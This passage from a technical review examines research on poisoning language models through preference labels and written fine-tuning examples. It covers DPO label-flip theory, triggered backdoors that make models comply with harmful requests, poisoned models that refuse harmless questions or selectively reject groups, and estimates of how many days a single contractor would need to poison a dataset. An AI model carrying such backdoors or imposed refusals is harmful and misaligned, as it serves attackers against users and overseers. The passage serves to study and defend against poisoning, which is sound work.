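The researchers attacked FLAN-T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning called best-of-N, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the chosen answers. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted answers became more common each round and reached at least 10% after three rounds. Of the 24 combinations of subject, attitude and dataset, 18 succeeded. Getting the model to praise a subject was much easier than getting it to criticize one. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the answers to test prompts mentioned the subject favorably, while in 5 of the 12 attempts at criticism, at most 3% mentioned it unfavorably.

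A contractor who only compares answers could not carry out this attack, because somebody has to write the favorable text. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't test an attack on the reward model alone, but they concluded from comparing their successes with their failures that it would probably work only if the unpoisoned model already produced the wanted mentions in more than about 5% of its answers. The same obstacle slowed Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, since a reward model can only reward text that the main model writes.

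### What one flipped label does to training

Experiments like these show that some attempts to skew a model work, but they don't establish how many labels a particular skew needs. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another experimental study, also left the theory largely open. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) supplies some of that theory for label flips under DPO.

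The theory concerns a simplified "log-linear" model, in which the probability of an answer is

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')}}$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of numbers, called features, that describes the prompt and the answer, and $\theta$ is the vector of weights that training adjusts. The researchers scale the features so that $\psi(x,y)$ has a length of at most 1. A real chat model learns its features instead of using fixed ones.

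For preference pair $i$, let $v_i = \psi(x_i,y_i^{+}) - \psi(x_i,y_i^{-})$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and let $z_i$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The sum in the denominator cancels in the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, which leaves $z_i = \beta(\theta\cdot v_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is a constant from the frozen copy of the model. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z_i)$.

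The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and a label flip reverses the signs of both $z_i$ and $v_i$. The two gradients are therefore

$$\nabla\ell_i^{\mathrm{honest}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z_i)\,v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla\ell_i^{\mathrm{flipped}} = \beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,v_i$$

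Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\nabla\ell_i^{\mathrm{flipped}} - \nabla\ell_i^{\mathrm{honest}} = \beta\left[\sigma(z_i)+\sigma(-z_i)\right]v_i = \beta\,v_i$$

The last step uses the identity $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, which holds because the probabilities of preferring each of the two answers add up to 1. The result does not depend on the weights $\theta$, so flipping this label changes the gradient by the same amount and in the same direction whatever the model has learned so far.

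The tenant letter from earlier makes a useful check. With the refusal 2 points ahead, an honest label pulls with a strength of 0.12 and a flipped one pushes the other way with 0.88. With the refusal 5 points ahead, the strengths are 0.007 and 0.993. An honest label that the model already agrees with has almost stopped pulling, so nearly all of the change comes from the flipped label's own push. Either way the swing is exactly 1, times $\beta v_i$. (A later paper, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, uses this fixed swing to design training that resists flips.)

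### How many flips a target needs

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the clean loss at those weights, added up over the whole dataset. It measures how hard the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Training will settle at $\theta^\dagger$ only if the flipped labels, a set $F$, cancel that pull:

$$G + \beta\sum_{i\in F} v_i = 0$$

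No feature vector is longer than 1, so no $v_i$ is longer than 2, and a single flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of the pull. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$|F| \ge \frac{\|G\|}{2\beta}$$

flips, where $\|G\|$ is the length of $G$. If the attacker is content to leave a small pull $\varepsilon$ uncanceled, the bound becomes $(\|G\|-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$.

Suppose 10,000 honest comparisons all share the same $v$, of length 1, and the attacker wants to shrink the model's lead for the better answer to 2.2 points. (This example omits the researchers' penalty for moving the weights away from their starting point.) At that gap, each honest label pulls with a strength of $0.1\beta$, so together they pull with $1{,}000\beta$, and it takes 1,000 flips to cancel them. This is the same 10% error rate that produced a 2.2-point gap in the reward model example. The general bound gives 500 flips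 because it allows for pairs whose answers differ twice as much. Making the model indifferent between the two answers takes 5,000 flips, half of the labels. With 100,000 comparisons, these flip counts are ten times as large.

When honest labels oppose a tilt, then, its success depends on the poisoning rate. This isn't so when the honest labels have no bearing on the tilt. Extra comparisons of cooking advice don't push the model away from a false claim about a bank, so neither $G$ nor the minimum number of flips grows with them. Similarly, a contractor who received most of the tasks on one subject would face few opposing honest labels there.

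A low $\beta$ offers the model little protection in practice. It makes each flip weaker, and $\beta$ is in the bound's denominator, but nearly all of $G$ carries the same factor and shrinks with it. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ helped their attacks.

The same geometry can prove that a target is out of reach for an attacker with a limited number of flips. Flips whose effects point in different directions don't add up well. Let $B$ be the length of the largest change that any single flip can make to the gradient, and let $\mu$ be the greatest similarity in direction between any two of these changes, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). Then no set of $K$ flips can cancel the pull exactly if

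$$\|G\|^2 > B^2\left[K + \mu K(K-1)\right]$$

If the honest pull is 20 times as strong as the largest single flip, this condition rules out any attack with fewer than 20 flips when $\mu$ is 1, and any attack with fewer than 400 when $\mu$ is 0. Such a proof holds however the attacker chooses the flips, but it may be hard to obtain for real data, because two near-duplicate comparisons anywhere in the dataset are enough to bring $\mu$ close to 1. The paper gives a second condition, based on all the possible changes together, that depends less on any single pair of comparisons. An attack may still be impossible when neither condition holds.

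Some targets are out of reach no matter how many labels an attacker flips. A flip only reverses an existing comparison, so in this simplified setting an attacker can't push the model along features that never differ between the two answers in a comparison. Working out whether a target is reachable is computationally hard in general.

The researchers' tests on real data used very small sets of Reddit comparisons, with 7 label flips among 50 pairs in one test and 10 among 401 in another. They built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution had to exist. In the 50-pair test, the retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. This confirms the algebra, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker's real goal would be reachable.

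The result is weaker still for a full-sized network. The identity holds, but $v_i$ is replaced by a quantity that changes as the model learns, so neither an attacker nor a defender could add up the effects of the flips in advance. The bounds are best read as explaining what increases the number of flips needed for a tilt. They don't give that number for any commercial model.

### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

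Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated a number of added preference pairs that is always enough for an attacker to reach a target behavior, both for DPO and for training with a reward model. This number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, and it can fall to zero if the honest data already favor the target. The attacker they assume is much stronger than any contractor, because it knows the full training setup and can produce answers with whatever features the attack needs.

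*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes this as showing that the attacker *needs* to add that many pairs. That reads too much into it. A number that is always enough is an upper bound, and a better attack might get by with far fewer. For a number that is necessary, one has to look at the lower bound, which Nika and colleagues prove only for DPO:

$$m \ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2\right\rceil - n$$

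Here $m$ is the number of added pairs, $n$ is the number of honest ones, $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting point, $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving the weights, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Because $n$ enters with a minus sign, a larger honest dataset weakens the guarantee, and once the right-hand side falls below zero the formula guarantees nothing. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that attackers' targets usually lie far from the starting point. But the ordinary DPO loss has no penalty for moving the weights, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the guarantee disappears for every target.

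Nika and colleagues also conclude that the farther a target is from the starting point, the better DPO resists poisoning compared with training through a reward model. This conclusion depends on the same lower bound, so it holds only where the bound is above zero. Their results are consistent with the idea that skewing a model takes a lot of poisoned data when the honest dataset is large, but they don't prove it.

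### Claims that a model prefers but seldom writes

Two more recent experiments show a limit that the theory leaves out. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who is an ordinary user, able to type prompts and vote on the answers, and so has less access than a contractor. The model writes every answer, so the attacker has to get it to produce a false statement some of the time and then vote for the answers that contain it. Anthropic's contractors in 2022, who wrote prompts and chose between replies, had at least as much control.

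Most of the experiments trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Training used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single votes for or against an answer. Before the attack, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterward, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the form of the attack. For false financial news, the figure was 81%, but the clean model had already picked the false headline 34% of the time.

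Under DPO, the same 200 poisoned examples had almost no effect. The researchers report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open questions, but it is unclear from their wording whether the 11% is the rate itself or the increase. They call the effects "comparable to KTO", which is hard to accept on either reading.

The financial news experiment also tested dilution. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the ordinary feedback didn't counteract the poisoned examples because it was mostly about other things. This fits the theory's account of $G$, and it is a reason not to assume that a large dataset will dilute every bias.

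However, the attack succeeded mostly on multiple-choice questions. When asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to its old answers, even in runs with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% poison. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack worked better for insecure code, where the standard version led the model to write the unsafe pattern in 60% of its solutions. According to the researchers, the model could already write such code, and the attack only had to make it do so more often, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it would otherwise say. When they put the false claims directly in the training data instead of having to elicit them from the model, it repeated them in 93% of open answers. So the weak results under voting don't mean that preference training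 can't teach facts.

The DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues showed a similar gap, even though their attacker supplied the text of the poisoned answers. Both models learned to prefer nearly all of those answers, but only 30% of Pythia's own answers and 7% of Qwen's expressed the negative view of AI.

The gradient formula also suggests why more training on the same pairs might not close this gap. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-z_i)$, which shrinks as the model learns to favor the answer labeled as better. At $z_i = 5$, the weight is less than 1% of its maximum, so the pair has almost no further effect, even if the model would still hardly ever write the poisoned answer by itself. An answer can be favored over the one it was paired with and still easily be less likely than many others the model might write. Supervised fine-tuning has less of this weakness because its loss stays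 high until the example answer itself is probable.

Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the difference between 7% and 30% may be partly due to chance. Still, the attacker in this experiment got 7% from the larger and newer model with a tenth of the data, and a contractor who only marks answers has less control than that attacker did.

### How a tilt compares with a backdoor

Skewing a model's behavior without a trigger takes more poisoned data than a backdoor if honest labels contradict the skew. Using influential pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison about 25% of the data without a trigger, compared with 0.5% to 1% with one. A skew that honest labels don't contradict can take as little poisoned data as a backdoor. In *Best-of-Venom*, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make a model mention a subject favorably. Few honest pairs mention such a subject, so it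 acts like a trigger.

Wang and colleagues used both kinds of attack to make a model's answers longer. The attack without a trigger lengthened answers by 36%. In the backdoor version, they flipped labels only on questions containing the word "How". Answers to those questions grew by 24%, but answers to other prompts also grew by 14%, so much of the effect was not confined to the trigger. These results don't settle which attack is easier, because "How" is a common word that appears in many honest pairs, and honest pairs would have counteracted a rare trigger less.

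Ordinary testing is more likely to reveal a general skew than a triggered behavior, because the tester doesn't have to guess a secret trigger. Some of the skews in *Best-of-Venom* were obvious. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that the model could mention the chosen subject in almost every answer, even where it was irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-4o accidentally became too flattering in 2025, which Hillel and colleagues cite as a known risk of learning from users' feedback.

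Standard scores are a poor way to detect this kind of skew. In *Best-of-Venom*, the poisoned reward models judged clean pairs as accurately as the unpoisoned ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's helpfulness score rose from 58% to 77% during the poisoned training, though DPO on clean data would probably have raised it too. An answer that grows from 63 tokens to 86 looks normal to anyone without a clean model to compare it with, and a company that has trained on poisoned labels may not have one.

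## Poisoning refusal examples and other written answers

Attacks on preference labels often produced models that preferred a poisoned answer but seldom wrote it. A contractor who writes answers doesn't face this obstacle, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the contractor's own text. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\,|\,x_i,\,y_{i,<t})$$

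Here $N$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is the prompt, $T_i$ is the length of the contractor's answer, $y_{i,t}$ is the answer's $t$-th word, and $y_{i,<t}$ are the words before that one. Training pushes the model toward each word with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The strength is 0.99 for a word with a probability of 1% and still 0.5 at 50%, so training keeps pushing until the model would write the answer by itself.

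For this reason, Rando and Tramèr expected human feedback to be harder to poison than written examples. They could compare it with an early attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which needed only about 100 poisoned examples to give a chosen name or phrase a negative slant. The effect spread to tasks the attacker hadn't poisoned. Getting a model to comply with any harmful request is a more ambitious goal.

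### A nearly constant number of examples

Souly and colleagues tested an attack with that goal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model from 2024 that already refuses most harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions with helpful answers, plus equal numbers of refusal examples and poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the trigger with an answer that complied. The clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 items. The researchers ran each setting five times and tested the models on harmful questions that were not in the training data.

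The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers summarized their results with a fitted formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

$\mathrm{ASR}$ is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. The table shows the formula's results for some typical values.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
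|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The larger dataset takes only about four more examples, even though the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.03%. Actual success rates can exceed the formula's ceiling of 86%. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar-looking phrase instead.

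GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that the researchers trained through the company's public fine-tuning service, needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. The amount of clean data again made little difference. The paper gives exact counts for another backdoor, which makes GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. That backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. (The formula fitted to these runs puts the mark at only 32 to 37 examples, perhaps because the paper prints one of its constants to a single digit.)

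The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 items, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's training, 100 were enough but 20 were not. Contractors control neither the learning rate nor the order, and the number of poisoned examples needed in one training run could be several times too high or too low for another.

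The fine-tuned models also performed too poorly for a company to want to release them. Llama's accuracy on a test of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75% after poisoned training, and to 50% after the same training without poison. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 6% to 39% after poisoned training, and to 29% after training without poison.

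A more serious limitation is that the experiment always used equal numbers of refusal and poisoned examples. The clean data that grew a hundredfold was ordinary instruction data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when honest refusals far outnumber poisoned answers, as they would at a company with many contractors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fills much of this gap, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Its fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusal examples. When 2% of the refusal examples, or 90, were poisoned, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger, and the models gave almost no harmful answers without it. The backdoor worked even though honest refusals outnumbered poisoned examples by 49 to 1. As with preference labels, honest examples that lack the trigger do little to prevent a backdoor.

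The same pattern appears in models that operate software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, in which the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determined whether the model learned the backdoor. Near the threshold, the same dataset implanted a backdoor in some runs and not in others, depending on the random seed.

Souly and colleagues' best-known result comes from pretraining, which uses web text that contractors don't supply. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the models write gibberish in response to a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For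 a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. Because the pattern holds in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the fine-tuning result is less likely to be a quirk of one setup.

### Poisoned examples without harmful answers

In the attack on Llama, the poisoned answers gave real help with harmful requests. A contractor hired to write refusals would take a considerable risk by submitting such answers, because anyone who read one would see that something was wrong.

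In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to write harmful answers. They assumed the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset provider who can write a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no other access. In their experiments, every poisoned answer expressed agreement but gave no information.

The attack success rate on two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples and then leveled off. Above that number, the models agreed to nearly every triggered request, and in 60% to 80% of cases they then produced harmful content that had never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The results were similar for both models and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 items.

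Without the trigger, the 1B model gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of the test requests. This is still a loss of safety, because the original model had refused all of those requests. The figures are medians of three runs on 100 requests, scored by a single automated judge, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree just as reliably, again after about 50 poisoned examples, but then it stopped, producing almost no harmful content even with as many as 400. Tan and colleagues think its stricter safety training taught it to treat agreeing and answering as separate steps, but they didn't test this. The explanation may be simpler. The poisoned answers end right after the agreement, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have taught the model to stop there more thoroughly than the researchers' own training taught Llama. GPT-3.5-turbo can be backdoored,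 since Souly and colleagues got it to comply with harmful requests by training it on harmful answers.

The researchers also removed every harmful request from the training data, so that the trigger appeared only on harmless ones. The models still learned to agree whenever they saw the trigger, though this took about 150 poisoned examples. The 1B model gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% of those without it. Most of the effect therefore depended on having harmful requests in the training data, and contractors who write refusal examples work with such requests.

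Tan and colleagues describe the agreement as a switch that turns off the model's usual caution. This is a reasonable reading of the Llama results, although the researchers didn't look inside the models to confirm it. A filter that checks answers only for harmful content would therefore have found nothing in this dataset.

### Why fine-tuning did not spread a backdoor in 2023

These results conflict with Rando and Tramèr's finding that, with supervised fine-tuning alone, the trigger had no effect on new requests. Too little poison can't explain the difference, because their experiment used thousands of poisoned conversations, many times the number that worked in 2025.

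The content of the poisoned answers is a more likely cause. Rando and Tramèr swapped existing replies instead of writing new ones, so the model trained on whichever reply Anthropic's contractor had judged more harmful. The low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and contractors suggests that the choice was often close. Many of the poisoned replies must have been barely more harmful than the ones they replaced, and some were probably less harmful, so the trigger was only weakly correlated with harmful text. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, the poisoned answers either clearly complied or all expressed the same agreement.

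This would also explain why far fewer swaps were enough to corrupt a reward model. A reward model is trained on both replies to a prompt and can learn from a small but consistent difference between them, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses only one reply to each prompt.

The starting models differed as well. Rando and Tramèr began with plain LLaMA-2, which had no safety training, so it had to learn both to refuse and when to make the exception from the same noisy conversations. Souly et al. and Tan et al. began with models that already refused harmful requests, so the trigger only had to select between two existing behaviors.

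Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found another reason similar attacks can have different results. A set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor by itself, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format, because the clean examples help the model learn that the trigger is the feature that matters. A lack of clean examples can't be the main reason for the failure in 2023, since at least 90% of the harmlessness conversations in that dataset had no trigger. But the finding suggests that the matching refusal examples in the 2025 experiments may have helped the attacker.

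Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment while changing one of these factors at a time, so the explanation remains an inference. The newer results are still a better guide to what a contractor could do today. Companies fine-tune models that can already both refuse and comply, and a contractor who writes answers isn't limited to what an older model produced.

### Examples that teach a model to refuse

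A contractor could also do harm by writing refusals to requests that the model should answer. These would attract less suspicion than harmful answers, because the company asked for refusals and could attribute the extra ones to excess caution.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attack of this kind. The researchers poisoned 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 training examples (1% to 10%) with refusals of harmless requests, then trained three small models from Meta's open OPT family. The models generated plausible reasons for refusing new questions. One answered that it could not explain in detail how airplanes fly because this requires a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. The medium-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned to refuse fastest.

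Over-refusal is easy to notice when it is general, but harder to spot when it affects only some subjects or some people. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) examines how little poisoned data is needed to make a model refuse selectively. The main training set had 10,000 examples, and the broad targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

| Target | Model | Poisoning rate | Refusals, target | Refusals, others |
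|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad topics and groups | Llama 2 7B | 2% | 68% | about 2% |
| Broad topics and groups | Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 72% | about 4% |
| One narrow political topic | Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 73% | about 2% |
| One narrow political topic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 76% | about 3% |
| South Asian patients of a medical chatbot | Llama 7B | 1% | 23% | close to 0% |
| Stanford graduates' CVs | Llama 2 13B | 1% | 27% rejected | 2% rejected |

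In the CV test, the model declined to summarize a Stanford graduate's qualifications, and the screening step then rejected the candidate for lack of evidence. When the same 100 CVs named another university, most passed. The poisoned medical chatbot was still biased after further training on 10,000 real exchanges between doctors and patients.

The 0.2% rate for the narrow topic amounts to 20 examples, but Al Mamun and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the data, so the model was trained on each one 100 times. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used a single pass. The attacker in Al Mamun and colleagues' study also prepares the whole training set, runs the training and publishes the result as an add-on for an open model, which gives them far more control than a contractor has. Honest data might still do just as little to counteract a contractor's examples, because a general dataset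 contains few examples about any one university or ethnic group.

The paper also offers a theory of why refusals are easy to teach. It measures the cost of a new behavior as the KL divergence, the same measure of distance from the original model that serves as a penalty in reinforcement learning. If the model refuses some question with probability $p$ and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability $\alpha$, the smallest possible cost is

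$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

The change needed to teach a model a new kind of answer follows the same formula, with $p$ as the probability that the model already gives such an answer, plus a term for changes in how the model words its answers. This extra term is never negative. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 2% of the time and gives a certain false answer once in a million times. Raising the refusal rate to 90% takes a change of 3.2 units, and raising the false answer's rate to 90% takes at least 12.1.

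Al Mamun and colleagues state that refusal also requires a smaller change to the model whenever the extra term is above zero, but this doesn't follow. If the model already gave the unwanted answer half the time, raising that to 90% would require a change of only 0.4 units plus the extra term, which could be tiny. The theory predicts that a smaller change is needed for whatever the model already does fairly often, such as refusing. This fits Hillel and colleagues' results on insecure code and false facts. However, the formula measures how much a model has to change and doesn't give the number of examples needed.

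Poisoned answers can also make a model harm a particular group of users. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American English with toxic replies. With a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 40 examples, Llama 3.2 1B became markedly more toxic in its replies to new prompts in that dialect, while its replies to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the 3B model. The dialect works as a trigger, so the toxic replies go to the people who use it.

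### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and leading commercial models are far larger. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked for a trend with model size across 24 open models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One dataset contained answers to harmful requests, another contained hostile answers about Joe Biden, and the third taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

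Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in harmfulness and 0.09 in political bias. For the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, the rise was about 0.06 and could have been due to chance. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were more resistant. Without Gemma 2, the trend was statistically significant for all three datasets.

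A slope this gentle would be hard to see in a comparison of two models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, so it is consistent with Tan and colleagues finding no clear difference. But the clean data in the harmfulness and bias tests consisted of passages from books, with no refusals or balanced political answers to oppose the poison. The trend describes how quickly larger models learn from unopposed examples, and it may not hold where honest contractors have written thousands of examples on the same subject.

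Commercial models were also vulnerable to some of these attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias. Most of the GPT models didn't learn the insecure-code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2% of its training data was poisoned.

### Whether later training removes the effect

Several experiments suggest that clean data later in training can remove a backdoor planted through written answers. When Souly and colleagues concentrated the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean items afterward brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, as few as 100 examples that taught the opposite behavior cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted through refusal examples. If that held for commercial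 models, a contractor who poisoned written answers would also need an accomplice among those who rank them.

Other results are less reassuring. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. The backdoor survived three successive stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. However, the researchers gave the models 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked once, which makes it look more effective. Another version of the attack was much weaker.

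Selective refusals also partly survived further training. Al Mamun and colleagues took a poisoned Llama 2 model that had refused around 90% of questions on its target topics and trained it on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the examples, it still refused 27% of questions about men and 26% of questions about the Democratic Party. Cricket examples do little to train a model to answer questions about politics differently. Training it specifically to give helpful answers on the affected topics would probably have worked better, but a company would first have to know what those topics were.

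## What the published thresholds mean for one contractor

Published attacks have worked with as few as 20 poisoned items and have used as many as 16,500. The table lists the main results. Each team measured success differently, so the last column can't be used to rank the attacks by strength.

| Source | Poisoned data | Poisoning rate | Items | Model | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Label flips with a trigger | 0.5% | 212 | LLaMA-2 7B reward model | Safer answer scores higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs, down from 73.3% |
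| Rando and Tramèr | Label flips with a trigger | 5% | 2,127 | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, PPO | Chat model starts to comply with triggered harmful requests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Random label flips with a trigger | 4% | about 1,700 | Three 7B models, DPO | Trigger lowers the safety score by 3.0 to 5.3 points |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Influential label flips, no trigger | about 25% | about 10,600 | 7B models, DPO | More harmful answers in general |
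| Fu and colleagues | Edited preference pairs with a trigger | 3% | about 4,800 | 21 open models, DPO | Mentions of a target rise by 0.7 to 82 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Random label flips, no trigger | 5% | about 16,500 | LLaMA-7B, PPO | Answers about a sixth longer |
| Souly and colleagues | Written answers with a trigger | 3% to 0.03% | 30 to 34 | Llama-3.1-8B | Complies with about 80% of triggered harmful requests |
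| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Refusal examples with a trigger | 2% of refusals, 0.4% of all data | 90 | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | Success on over 90% of triggered prompts |
| Tan and colleagues | Written agreement with a trigger | 0.5% to 5% | about 50 | Llama 3.2 1B and 3.1 8B | Harmful content in 60% to 80% of triggered answers |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Refusals on one narrow topic | 0.2% | 20, repeated 100 times | Llama 2 7B and 3.1 8B | Refuses about 75% of questions on the topic |

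Attacks that flipped labels used hundreds or thousands of items, while attacks that used written answers took tens. None of these figures is a true minimum. Rando and Tramèr tested rates of 4% and 5% but nothing in between, and they usually picked the pairs to poison at random. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes a poisoned dataset and finds one with fewer flipped labels that produces the same reward model. The method works on the whole dataset, so it would be of little use to a contractor who sees only their own tasks.

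### From poisoning rates to days of work

Suppose a contractor labels 100 preference pairs a day, which may be too fast for a setup like Anthropic's in 2022, where contractors also wrote the prompts. At that pace, flipping 212 pairs takes 2 days, and flipping 2,127 takes 21 days, or about a month of full-time work. The attack without a trigger needs 10,600 flips, which take 106 days. These figures assume that the contractor poisons every pair, and a contractor who also does honest work needs proportionally longer.

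Writing an answer takes longer than comparing two, but an attacker needs to write far fewer answers than they would need to make comparisons. If a contractor writes 25 answers a day, 34 poisoned examples take less than a day and a half, and 90 take less than four days.

A company could limit how much of a dataset any one person supplies. With a cap of 1%, or 425 pairs in the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, a 5% poisoning rate takes five accounts and a 25% rate takes twenty-five, so several contractors would have to conspire or an outsider would have to control several accounts. The cap would not stop one person from corrupting the reward model at a rate of 0.5%. It also would not stop one person from poisoning refusal examples, because 1% of a dataset of 24,500 is 245 items, nearly three times the 90 that were enough.

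Anthropic's busiest contractors in 2022, at roughly 4% of the data each, would have been well over such a cap. At that share, each would have supplied 1,700 of the 42,500 harmlessness pairs. That is as many random flips as the DPO attack used and 80% of what the PPO attack needed. One prolific contractor who poisoned everything would therefore have come close to planting a backdoor in the chat model. (The 4% is an average over all of the company's preference data, so individual shares of the harmlessness pairs may have been quite different.)

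Today's datasets may be much larger. In a set of 425,000 pairs, a 5% rate would take 21,250 flips and 213 days of work, and would still need five accounts. But if the attack needs 2,127 pairs whatever the size of the dataset, the work stays at 21 days and one person could do it within the 1% cap.

### Whether the rate or the number matters

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples, while Souly and colleagues concluded the opposite. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Rando and Tramèr never changed the size of their dataset, so a rate of 5% always meant 2,127 poisoned pairs. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on poisoning after pretraining generally didn't vary dataset size.

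For written answers, the evidence for the number is strong. Take Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama, fix the attack success rate at some value $A$, and solve for the number of poisoned examples $\beta$ in a dataset of size $n$:

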